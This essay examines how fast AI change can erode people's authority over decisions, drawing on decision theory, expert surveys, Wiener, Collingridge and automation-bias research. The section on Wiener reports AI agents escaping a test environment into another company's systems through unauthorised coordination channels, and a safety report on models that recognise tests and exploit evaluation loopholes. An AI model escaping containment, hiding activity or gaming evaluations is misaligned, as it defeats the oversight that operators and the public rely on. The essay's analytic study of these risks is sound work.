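# How rapid AI change can erode human authority over decisions, and what that means for freedom and autonomy

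## Deciding, and deciding who decides

Decision-making authority is a person's recognised and usable power to decide a matter, or to choose who or what decides it. Everyone delegates some of it. People hand their tax returns to accountants, legislatures leave pollution limits to agencies, and patients leave much of their treatment to doctors. People can now also delegate to artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that perform tasks that used to require human judgment. These systems can make a great many small decisions cheaply and at once. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers worry about how fast this is happening. If the systems change faster than people and institutions can adapt, authority may pass to the machines, or to whoever runs them, without the people concerned agreeing to it, and they may find it hard to take back.

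Such a loss would affect both freedom and autonomy, which people tend to treat as the same thing in ordinary speech. Freedom, as used here, is being able to choose and act without interference from others or subjection to their unchecked power. Autonomy is governing one's own life by one's own values and reasons. Philosophers dispute both definitions, but the two ideas are clearly different. A prisoner with firm convictions may keep a good deal of autonomy despite having very little freedom, while someone who does whatever an app suggests may have little autonomy even though nobody constrains them.

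### Strategies for not deciding

A first-order decision is a decision about what to do in a particular case, such as which treatment to accept or which appointment to take. A second-order decision is a decision about how first-order decisions will be made, including who or what will make them. The terms come from *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998), which uses the second term slightly more narrowly, for strategies that people adopt in advance to avoid an ordinary decision or make it easier. The wider sense above also includes a person's decision to keep a matter in her own hands.

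They start from the premise that most people know their own judgment may be wrong, and that getting it right can take time and money or cause anxiety or regret. If perfect judgment carried none of these burdens, it would generally be best to decide every case on its merits. Because it does carry them, a sensible person tries to limit the combined burden of making decisions and making bad ones. Strategies for doing this differ in how many mistakes they allow, when they require effort, and from whom. For example, a patient with a chronic illness may have a dozen appointments a year to arrange.

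| Strategy | How she might book her appointments | Effort beforehand | Effort when an appointment comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Never before ten in the morning | High | Low |
| Presumption | Not before ten, unless a strong reason turns up | High | Low, unless such a reason appears |
| Standard | "Reasonably soon, and not too early" | Varies | Varies, since she must still work out what is reasonable |
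| Routine | The first Monday of every month | High | Low |
| Small steps | One visit to a new specialist before she agrees to a course of them | Low | Low |
| Picking | Whichever slot heads the list | Low | Low |
| Delegation | Her sister, or a software assistant, chooses | Low | Possibly high, but the delegate bears it |

A rule settles nearly everything in advance, but it produces some bad results because its maker could not foresee every case. A speed limit, for example, applies even to a careful driver rushing a friend to hospital. A presumption avoids some of these errors by allowing for rebuttal. It differs subtly from a rule with a list of exceptions, because someone following the rule has to find out whether an exception applies before she acts, whereas someone following a presumption can go ahead until she learns of a reason to stop. Standards leave more to be decided in each case.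 Judges have refused to put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt", and Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit see the sense in that, since a fixed figure of, say, 97 per cent would suit some crimes and defendants badly. But whoever applies a standard has to think it through afresh each time. Routines resemble habits, except that people adopt them deliberately, as when a commuter chooses to drive the same road every day even though another would sometimes be quicker.

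Picking and small steps demand little at either point. To pick is to settle a matter without reasons, by tossing a coin or taking the first box of cereal on the shelf. People do it when little is at stake, and also, more surprisingly, when so much is at stake that they do not know how to begin comparing the options. Small steps do involve reasons, but the person commits herself to very little at a time: a couple lives together before deciding whether to marry. (The original catalogue has an eighth entry, mental shortcuts such as voting by party in a local election. It also has an empty-looking corner for people who agonise both beforehand and at the moment of choice, where Hamlet lives. Returning to the subject alone twenty-five years later, Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, was kinder to that corner, and allowed that leaving a marriage or starting a war may deserve hard thought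 at both times.)

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit argue that small, reversible steps are especially valuable when circumstances change quickly, because events may confound any rule people set today. They draw on computer experiments by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who asked participants to solve the problems of a simulated region by, for example, improving the care of cattle, immunising children or drilling wells. Most participants eventually caused a calamity because they did not see how one intervention would affect the whole system. The few who succeeded moved in small, reversible steps. A simulation like this proves little about any real technology, but the reasoning applies reasonably well to AI. Someone who cannot tell what next year's version of an assistant will be like has better reason to delegate a decision to it temporarily than permanently.

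Delegation is the only strategy in the table that shifts the effort to someone else. It ranges from asking a friend for advice, to arrangements in which the delegator has the final say, to giving a trustee full authority. It makes sense when making the decision would be a heavy burden and a trustworthy delegate is available. It also brings three complications, all of which become more serious when the delegate is a machine.

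Delegates make second-order decisions of their own, meaning that they choose how to decide. The American tax authority, to which Congress delegates, prefers to write rules, while the American labour relations board prefers to decide case by case. A wife whose husband leaves a matter to her may consult her sister. A patient's software assistant may likewise apply a fixed rule or pass a booking on to another program, and the patient will not have chosen either method.

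The delegator also has to keep some control over the delegate. She can treat the delegate as a mere adviser, object when things go wrong, or retain the power to end the arrangement. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit suggest that it may be enough for the delegate to know she has this last power. That is plausible for a friend or a government agency, which has something to lose, but much less so for software. The threat may still work on the company that sells the software, although losing one patient's business matters little to a company. The delegator may therefore have to actually end the arrangement, whereas with a human delegate the power to end it might have been enough.

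The last complication is that choosing a delegate takes effort. Somebody has to decide whether to delegate and to whom, and a patient comparing assistants she cannot easily test may spend more effort on this than she would on booking the appointments herself.

Besides effort and mistakes, Sunstein considers responsibility. People sometimes want to keep a decision even though somebody else would make it better, or to give one up even though somebody else would make it worse. He allows that a failure of responsibility might count as a kind of cost, but holds that it differs in quality from the others and that no single scale could measure them all. The earlier essay had already noticed that some elected officials refuse to hand a question to people who know more about it, on the ground that voters elected them to answer it. Effort and mistakes may settle whether it is wise to delegate a decision,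 but not who was entitled to delegate it.

### The power to decide again

Luciano Floridi and colleagues put that last question at the centre of the principle of autonomy in *AI4People* (2018), a proposed ethical framework for AI that borrows four of its five principles from medical ethics. They argue that people should keep the power to decide which decisions to take. People may hand over a decision when they have an overriding reason, such as that a machine will make it more effectively, but they should be able to take it back.

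This principle is permissive. Someone who hands all her appointments and investments to a machine does not violate it, provided that she chose to hand them over and can undo it. The principle is also almost entirely about second-order decisions. Floridi and colleagues do not ask that humans make any particular share of first-order decisions, so a world in which machines made most of them could in theory comply.

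It therefore matters a good deal what counts as being able to undo a delegation. Floridi and colleagues ask that people be able to override it in principle. To revoke it in practice, people also need a working alternative to the machine and the skill to use it. A person may have the right to take a decision back but lack both the alternative and the skill.

### Authority, control and capacity

Talk of "losing control to AI" conflates authority, control and capacity, which people can lose separately. Authority, at its simplest, is a recognised power to settle a matter. Control is causal influence over what happens, and capacity is the ability to judge the matter.

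The booking manager at the patient's clinic could lose her authority, her control or her capacity while keeping the other two. She loses only her authority if the clinic dismisses her on a Friday and forgets to cancel her password. On Monday she can still move every appointment in the diary, and she knows better than anyone how to do it well. She loses only her control if she keeps her job but the booking software freezes. She still has the right to decide who sees which doctor, and she still knows how the week should run, but nothing she types has any effect. She loses only her capacity if, after ten years of automatic scheduling, she cannot tell a good timetable from a bad one. The clinic still requires her approval, and her click still sends out the letters, but she approves whatever appears on the screen.

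The three are separable, but they support one another. If the software freezes for a morning, the manager's authority survives. If nobody ever repairs it and the staff learn to work around her, she is left with only a job title, which is why the definition of authority includes the word "usable". Losing capacity has the same effect more slowly, since a manager who can no longer draw up a timetable cannot realistically take the job back from the machine, whatever her contract allows.

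Losses of skill, of influence over outcomes and of formal rights also require different evidence, because evidence of one is at best indirect evidence of another. An auditor who checked the clinic's sign-off procedures would find nothing wrong with the manager who approves everything, but a psychologist who tested her skill would find a great deal wrong. In the dismissed manager's case, the auditor would find the problem and the psychologist would not.

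### One appointment, three arrangements

Return to the patient, and give her three different ways of arriving at the same appointment.

(a) She reads the list of free slots and takes Thursday at 10.40.

(b) She gives a software assistant access to her calendar and lets it book for her, a permission she can withdraw at any time. It books Thursday at 10.40.

(c) Patients at her clinic used to choose their own appointment times. The clinic has given that choice to an AI system without asking them, and she gets a message to come on Thursday at 10.40.

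Under (a) the patient makes the first-order decision herself. Under (b) and (c) a machine makes it, and its decision is the same in both cases. The two machines could even run the same program. Studying the software would not reveal how (b) and (c) differ, because the difference lies in who decided that the software should choose and who can decide that it should stop. The patient holds this second-order authority over her own assistant but not over the clinic's system. Using that authority to let the assistant choose may be sensible, and Sunstein has defended choosing not to choose as itself an exercise of freedom.

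The clinic's managers, not the machine, made the second-order decision, and they can reverse it. The patient therefore lost her choice to other people, who acted through the machine. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit observe that law or society sometimes makes a second-order decision on another person's behalf, as it does for prisoners and young children and has done, at some times and places, for women. They suggest that paternalism can be understood as delegation without consent, and they think the usual motive is a belief that the person would keep making mistakes. The clinic's managers need not believe that about their patients. They may only want shorter telephone queues, but that makes it no easier for a patient to get her choice back.

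Automating a decision does not by itself show that anybody has lost authority over it. That depends on who made the decision before and who makes it now. A clinic manager might fairly point out that the diary belongs to the clinic. Patients never decided the opening hours or which doctors work on Thursdays, and in many clinics a receptionist allotted the times long before any software did. A patient who never had a recognised say over her appointment times does not lose one when a program replaces the receptionist, although she may find the program harder to argue with. In the earlier example, however, the patient did have a say, and the clinic removed it.

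One of the two machine arrangements can also turn into the other without any change to the patient's permission. If nearly everyone at the clinic comes to use an assistant, the clinic might reasonably close its telephone line and stop publishing the list of free slots. The patient could still withdraw her permission, but she would have no way to book for herself. Or the list might remain, but after some years she forgets which tests have to come before which consultation, and would do the task badly if she took it back. In both cases she freely made a second-order decision at the start and later lost the means to revise it. The change can also go the other way. The clinic could tell its patients about the system and let those who wish choose their own times. The patient would then have a way out, but only after somebody else had decided to put her in the system.

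The example shows an ambiguity in Floridi and colleagues' principle that people should keep the power to decide which decisions to take. "People" can mean each person or humanity as a whole. The patient's own assistant satisfies the principle on either reading. The clinic's system violates it if "people" means each person, but satisfies it if the word means humanity as a whole, because people in the clinic's office chose the system and can switch it off. Their ability to reverse the choice is worth having, but it doesn't give the patient the same power. A society could keep every machine under some human's authority and still leave most of its members with very little authority of their own.

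The structure is the same when the decision is about a course of treatment instead of an appointment, but the stakes are much higher.

### The loss as a recognised risk

Specialists in AI risk now list losses of this kind alongside cyberattacks and fraud. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks, including "loss of human agency and autonomy". They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

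The experts worked with a definition that covers both humans delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that "diminish human control and autonomy". The possible results it lists are people feeling disempowered, "losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life trajectory", or becoming "cognitively enfeebled".

Applied to the clinic, this definition is broad. Its first half could cover a patient who freely hands important choices to her own assistant, even though she can take them back tomorrow. Its second half covers the patient whose clinic never asked her. The two cases differ in consent and reversibility, which the definition doesn't mention. It also mixes two kinds of result, since enfeeblement is a loss of capacity and disempowerment is closer to a loss of authority. The public summary of the study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*,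 describes people as being left disempowered, whereas the study's definition describes them as feeling disempowered. This difference matters because a patient who is content with Thursday at 10.40 may not feel disempowered, even though she has lost her say over the appointment.

The experts did not place loss of human agency and autonomy among the top five risks, either by expected severity or by how many named it as a main worry. They assigned probabilities to five levels of harm for the five years to 2030. Assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, the risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation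 of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities. Even assuming pragmatic countermeasures, however, the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including loss of agency and autonomy, at least a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, a category that includes a million deaths, losses of 100 billion dollars or the global collapse of democracy.

One should probably not read a great deal into the placing. The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, but not the loss of a person's say over her own life. An expert who thought that loss grave had to express it as one of the listed harms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may be easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social change, and that this could have shifted the estimates. The panel was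 also partly self-selected, and 79 per cent of it came from Europe or North America. Ignorance of the subject is a less likely explanation, since 127 of the experts claimed relevant knowledge of this risk, and only two other risks had a higher number.

The five-year horizon is also an argument against a slow process. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because the worst results might come later but might be preventable only within the next five years. Another put the chance of catastrophe from this risk at 10 per cent under present practice and 5 per cent with modest countermeasures, reasoning that such measures seldom address a gradual loss of human influence. These are individual judgments, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

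In their written comments, the experts also disagree about who should prevent the loss. The expert who gave those two figures held the user primarily responsible, and looked for a remedy in people's knowledge of AI and their critical thinking when they delegate. Another held the developers of general-purpose AI primarily responsible, who set a system's design and limits before anybody delegates anything to it. The first view is partly persuasive for the patient with her own assistant, because she chose it and could have chosen more carefully. It doesn't apply to the patient whose clinic made the change, because she never delegated.

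## The speed of AI change compared with human adaptation

AI has several speeds, and they threaten people's choices in different ways. Capability speed is how fast developers improve what AI systems can do. Adoption speed is how fast people and organisations start using them. Operating speed is how fast a system acts once it is running. People often say that AI is advancing faster than society can adapt. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, for example, warns in a short video commentary that governments, companies, schools and families are struggling to keep pace. The warning is plausible but imprecise, because it does not distinguish between these speeds.

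The speeds at which AI systems act, improve and spread can vary independently. Share-trading programs have acted within fractions of a second for many years, although few firms run them. A laboratory could double a medical model's abilities in a year without any hospital buying it, and a program that has not improved could spread to every clinic in a country because its price has fallen.

The patient with a dozen appointments a year could lose her say through capability speed, adoption speed or operating speed. Capability speed would harm her if she gave a booking assistant access to her calendar in January because she liked its caution, and in June the company put a more capable model behind the same name that started moving her other engagements to make room for the clinic. Her permission would still stand, but she gave it to a different system. Adoption speed would harm her if the clinic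 closed its telephone line because so many other patients had assistants, while she was still deciding whether to use one. Operating speed would harm her if a doctor fell ill and the clinic's software reassigned four hundred appointments in a minute, giving her slot to somebody else before she had read the message.

### The steps of adaptation

To adapt to a change, people have to notice it, understand it, form a view, act on it, and revise what they did if it turns out badly. Each step takes time. Suppose a clinic's booking software starts giving elderly patients the earliest slots, which many of them cannot reach by bus. The receptionists might need three months to notice the pattern, and the booking manager two more to find its cause. The doctors and a patients' group might then take three months to agree on what they want, and the supplier four months to make the change. If the supplier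 releases a new model every six months, this year-long process would correct a fault in a model the clinic had stopped using, and the correction might do harm in the new one.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe control in a similar way. They define it broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and hold that it requires a continuous loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing fails if the indicators lag behind events, deciding fails through paralysis or rigidity, and intervening fails if the action comes at the wrong time. They point out that people have long been able to lose control in these ways, and that none of this requires a superintelligent machine. The clinic could fall behind its software even if that software were quite simple.

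Rapid change is a particular problem for consent. If an AI system changes before a person has finished considering it, her consent applies to a version that no longer exists. Her consent lapses only if the change affects something she relied on, such as the assistant leaving her other engagements alone. People often consent to things that later change. For example, a customer doesn't reconsider her bank whenever it replaces its computers, and a patient doesn't stop trusting a doctor who has taken a course. The number of new releases is therefore a poor measure of how much consent has lapsed. But a person can't tell whether a change affects something she relied on until she has noticed and understood it, which is what she lacked the time to do.

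Fast change also weakens the advice to take small, reversible steps, which Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit recommend for unstable circumstances. A small step is informative only if its effects appear before the next step. A patient who lets her AI assistant book one appointment as a trial learns how that model behaves, but if a new model books the second appointment, what she learned may not apply.

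### Wiener on slow people and fast machines

Norbert Wiener (1960), the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may lose effective control of machines "by the very slowness of our human actions." He attacked the common belief that a machine must remain subject to its makers, who can interfere with it or change its policy whenever they like. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but if understanding it takes them longer than the machine takes to act, their criticism will come too late to matter. He compared them to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

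His main evidence came from draughts programs that adjusted their strategy by studying records of past games. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. This is weak evidence of a serious loss of control, since the programmer could switch the machine off and nothing depended on the game. But it does support a narrower premise of the argument, that the maker of a learning machine may be unable to foresee what it will do.

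Wiener also saw that being able to stop a machine is not enough. People with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but they fall over because they cannot sense what position their bodies are in. Someone in charge of a machine may likewise have a working switch and not know when to use it. In July 2026, for example, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a cybersecurity test at the developer OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board. They had first opened unauthorised channels in May, but OpenAI did not detect the activity until mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

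Two months is plenty of time to stop a computer program, so slow human reactions cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI lacked information about what its agents were doing. The owner in Wiener's bottle factory example also lacks information. He sets the plant to produce as much as possible, and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory does not need to run fast for this to happen. Near the end of his article, Wiener says the difficulty arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

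The argument is strongest where a machine's actions are both fast and irreversible. Where they are fast but reversible, people can often protect themselves by building in a delay. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically after a steep fall in prices, and the clinic could hold every reassigned slot for a day before giving it to someone else. But delays cost money and give up some of the speed the clinic bought the software for, so it might not include them.

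Wiener's remedy was for people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with the machines' performance. Horvitz and West, in a 2026 editorial in the journal *Science*, warn that human understanding of AI is instead declining. Their warning is an opinion, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than a hundred experts helped to prepare, gives some reason to take it seriously. It reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in their evaluations. A developer can therefore test a model before release, as Wiener would have wished, and still miss a dangerous capability.

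### The pacing problem

Technology tends to change faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it, which is known as the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that technology was accelerating while the law was, if anything, slowing down, because legislation often stalls, regulation becomes rigid and courts take years. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others escape meaningful oversight.

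An obsolete rule can be deceptive because it seems to protect people. For example, a rule entitling patients to a reply from the booking office within two days would have made sense when a clerk kept the diary. It would do little for a patient whose slot a program reassigns in a second, although the clinic could truthfully report that it complies. In his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Andrew Askland observes that privacy rules often address a "snapshot" of a technology that has already changed. He rejects the idea that people should simply get used to the gap between technology and oversight, arguing that judges, legislators and regulators all apply principles to facts and cannot do this well when they misunderstand the facts.

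The European Union's AI Act shows how AI can change faster than the law. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021. ChatGPT, which made general-purpose AI familiar to the public, appeared in November 2022, and lawmakers had to add rules for such models while the bill was under discussion. The act's first duties for high-risk systems are now due to apply from December 2027, about 79 months after the proposal.

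One way to express the gap is to count how often AI capabilities double in that time. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, has a widely used measure called the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then run AI systems on the same tasks. Systems succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and the 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not the system.

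METR originally found that the horizon of the leading systems doubled about every seven months, and more recent estimates are closer to four. The number of doublings in a period is its length divided by the doubling time:

79 ÷ 7 ≈ 11 doublings

79 ÷ 4 ≈ 20 doublings

The result depends heavily on which rate is used. The seven-month rate gives eleven doublings, a factor of about 2,000, which would turn a horizon of one minute into about 34 hours. The four-month rate gives twenty doublings, a factor of about a million, which would turn the same minute into more than eight years of full-time work. Both figures are hypothetical, since part of the period still lies ahead and the rate has not been constant. If the seven-month rate held until the end of 2023 and the four-month rate applied from then on, the total would be about 16 doublings.

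Bengio and colleagues provide a rough check on the slower rate. They report that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That is at least a threefold increase in twelve months, or a doubling time of seven and a half months or less. Because they describe reliable performance, a stricter standard than success half the time, the two figures agree on the pace of improvement but not on the level of ability.

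The calculation is weak evidence of how much society has changed. Unlike much ordinary work, most of the tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success. A system that succeeds only half the time would be useless to a clinic. Most importantly, the time horizon measures what a system can do, not what people have let it do. Booking an appointment takes a person a couple of minutes. Once a program can do that reliably, doubling the horizon from one day to two doesn't affect a patient's authority over her diary, but the clinic's managers could take that authority away with a vote.

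The comparison also somewhat overstates how slowly the law moves. Parts of the AI Act applied well before the high-risk duties, and legislators deliberately give those affected time to comply. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU later postponed them by sixteen months. Some of the 79 months therefore reflects a decision to wait rather than an inability to go faster. Claims that technology outruns the law can also serve people who would rather not be regulated. Torreggiani and colleagues cite the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz on steam-age industrialists who argued that rapid innovation made rules obsolete. Deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s.

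Faster legislation would not close the gap by itself. For only one doubling to occur between a law's proposal and its application, a legislature would have to finish in four to seven months. That would leave little time to consult the people the law affects, so those people would still lose their say. Rules that set a general duty, such as giving patients a usable way to contest a booking, may last longer than rules about particular software, but somebody still has to work out what the duty requires of each new system.

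### Collingridge's dilemma

Lawmakers cannot easily solve the pacing problem by starting sooner, for a reason David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could control it fairly easily, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become costly and slow. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) calls this, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but a legislature that could pass a law in an afternoon would avoid much of the pacing problem and still face Collingridge's dilemma, because people learn about many consequences only once a technology is in use.

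The two halves of the dilemma are also connected, because people learn about a technology by using it, and using it makes them depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and how groups with an interest in keeping it then obstruct control. The clinic's managers might learn after two years that the booking software treats some patients badly. By then they will have dismissed the receptionists and signed a longer contract, and the doctors will have arranged their working weeks around the new timetable. The managers will still have the authority to go back, but doing so will have become expensive.

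Adoption speed matters most here. If a technology spreads slowly, the first clinics to use it discover its faults while most others still have receptionists, but if it spreads quickly, many clinics may depend on it before any of them knows what is wrong. A slow rollout comes about as close as possible to escaping the dilemma, because some people learn about the faults while others can still act on that knowledge.

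Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. This extends Collingridge's argument to safeguards, since a bad safeguard can become as hard to remove as a bad technology. For example, the clinic might keep a rule that a human must approve every booking long after staff know that the reviewer approves everything.

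Collingridge proposed ways to keep control of technology despite his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite the dilemma and neglect these remedies. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct, technologies that tolerate error, a range of technical options so that society does not rely on one, and systems made of many small units rather than a few very large ones. These remedies preserve the ability to respond once a technology's consequences appear, without requiring anyone to predict them, and they suit second-order decisions particularly well. For example, a clinic that keeps a published list of slots and one trained receptionist can respond to problems with its software without having predicted them.

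The weakness of these remedies is that they have to be in place early. Keeping a receptionist looks wasteful while the software works, and helps only if the software fails. The remedies also help the clinic more than the patient. A manager who keeps three suppliers in reserve preserves her own freedom to switch, but may never ask patients which one they prefer.

### Rosa on social acceleration

Society keeps changing while a technology matures, according to the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, although Collingridge's dilemma is easiest to picture if society stands still. Rosa's theory concerns modern life in general and predates today's AI. His 2003 paper *Social Acceleration* examined the ethical and political consequences of what he called a desynchronised high-speed society, and he later developed the theory in a book with the same main title. He distinguishes technological acceleration,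 as in transport, communication and production, from the acceleration of social change, which affects knowledge, institutions and personal relationships. He also finds that the pace of life is rising, which is puzzling because time-saving machines ought to leave people with more time.

His explanation is that these accelerations feed one another. The book's publisher describes people as standing on "slipping slopes", needing faster lives and faster technology to stay in place as the ground moves beneath them. On this account, a patient would get an assistant because she is short of time, her employer and clinic would come to expect quicker replies from people with assistants, and she would end up as busy as before. By adapting, she would also add to the change that other people have to adapt to.

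Rosa also writes of the "shrinking of the present", meaning that past experience remains a reliable guide to the future for less and less time. People who delegate a decision rely on what they know about the delegate, and that knowledge now goes out of date sooner. A patient who had used the same receptionist for ten years had good reason to trust him, but ten years of using booking software may be little help in judging this year's model.

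According to the philosopher Bart Zantvoort, Rosa traces burnout, depression, alienation and the failure of political institutions to acceleration. One cause is unlikely to explain so much, and the theory's breadth makes it hard to test. For example, a patient may feel rushed because the clinic has too few doctors, a shortage that new software didn't cause and may not worsen. Rosa's account is more useful as a description of how one adjustment can create the need for another than as proof that everything is speeding up.

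Some scholars think talk of speed is part of the problem. *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* criticises the habit of treating the speed of computers as a metaphor for the speed of change and of technological progress, so that each new release seems to make the previous one irrelevant. It reports that AI students describe their degrees as having sell-by dates. If people believe that nothing learned about last year's systems still applies, they may neglect law and ethics that do still apply. For example, a patient still has an interest in knowing who decided on her treatment when a new model replaces an old one.

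### The case that AI is a normal technology

The fullest statement of the opposing view is a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI may eventually transform society as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. Their argument depends on separating four processes: researchers invent new methods, companies turn the methods into products, people and organisations adopt the products, and the technology diffuses as firms, professions and laws reorganise around it. Invention may be very fast, they argue, but diffusion goes only as fast as people and institutions change.

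Narayanan and Kapoor use electric power as their main precedent for AI. For almost forty years after the first central generating station, electricity barely raised productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and leaving everything else alone. Productivity rose only after they rearranged the building, the flow of work and the training of staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet the same obstacles, since a model that passes a bar examination is still a long way from doing a lawyer's job.

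Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because reliability problems, regulation and legal liability restrain its use. One of their examples is a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers evaluated it in a hospital. They also reject the idea that people must surrender control as machines become more capable. They think a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them.

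If they are right, the speed of capability gains matters much less than the doublings suggest. Institutions are slow to use AI as well as to regulate it, and the same committees and budgets would delay both. People would then have years to notice, understand and object. This is a serious argument, and adoption figures can partly test it.

Figures for American firms support fairly well the claim that AI is improving faster than firms are adopting it. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. At that pace, half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would be using AI in early 2031. If the share instead keeps growing by the same proportion, it will double about every 28 months, while METR's time horizon will double at least four times in that period, even at the slower rate.

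The figures for individuals are quite different. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, so the number doubled, on average, in less than eight months. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, and find that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. They also stress that use is uneven, with more than half the population using AI in some countries but probably still less than 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Torreggiani and colleagues cite a Microsoft estimate that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age population uses AI.

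The contrast between firms and individuals is what one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. A person can start using a chatbot in a minute, whereas a firm has to change how it works. But none of these figures measures how much authority people or firms hand over to AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as a weekly user but has given up almost no authority. A firm counts as using AI whether it uses it to draft a newsletter or to choose which staff to dismiss. The rapid growth in users therefore does not refute the normal-technology view, and the slow growth among firms does not show that people still make the important decisions.

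Adoption figures also leave out how systems change after they are adopted. A clinic might take two years to decide to use an AI system, but the supplier can then replace the underlying model whenever a better one is ready, without the clinic having to deliberate again. The obstacles that slow a technology's adoption do much less to slow later changes to it. Every survey could therefore show AI spreading slowly through a country while the systems already in use there changed almost as fast as AI capabilities improved.

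An average adoption rate also reveals little about how soon change reaches any particular person. With 22 per cent of firms using AI, a legislature may have several years to make law before the technology is everywhere. A patient whose clinic replaced its receptionists with an AI system on Monday has had no such time, and the fact that most other clinics still employ receptionists does not help her get the appointment she wanted.

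## How people hand decisions to AI without choosing to

People hand some decisions to AI gradually, without choosing to. When a clinic replaces its receptionists with AI, somebody has made a decision that patients can object to, but a gradual handover has no such moment. Suppose a patient with a dozen appointments a year has an assistant that can only suggest times. At first she checks her calendar and the bus timetable before accepting a suggestion. The suggestions are nearly always good and checking takes two minutes, so by spring she accepts them at a glance. In June an update changes the default, and the assistant now books each slot unless she objects within the hour. By autumn she deletes the confirmations unread, so the assistant decides when she goes to the clinic.

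Suppose a woman gradually stops checking the appointments an AI suggests. Each step is reasonable. If one suggestion in a hundred is wrong, and a wrong one wastes an hour, checking saves her an average of 0.6 minutes per appointment and takes two minutes. But she never made this comparison, so nothing prompts her to make it when the figures change. If a new model made ten times as many mistakes, checking would save six minutes per appointment, and she would still be deleting the confirmations unchecked. The habit may also carry over to suggestions about which specialist to see, where a mistake could do far more harm than wasting an hour.

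### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output with too little checking. A person may act on bad advice, or may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Researchers first described the tendency in aviation and later found it in medicine.

The patient's case suggests that the effort of checking matters. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. Whoever designs the screen therefore influences how many corrections people make by deciding how much work each one takes.

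An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Expertise helped, but even among very experienced readers the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Hospitals would probably soon stop using a product that erred this often, and the figures don't show how many cancers doctors miss in practice. The experiment also can't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to the effect, because every reader saw them.

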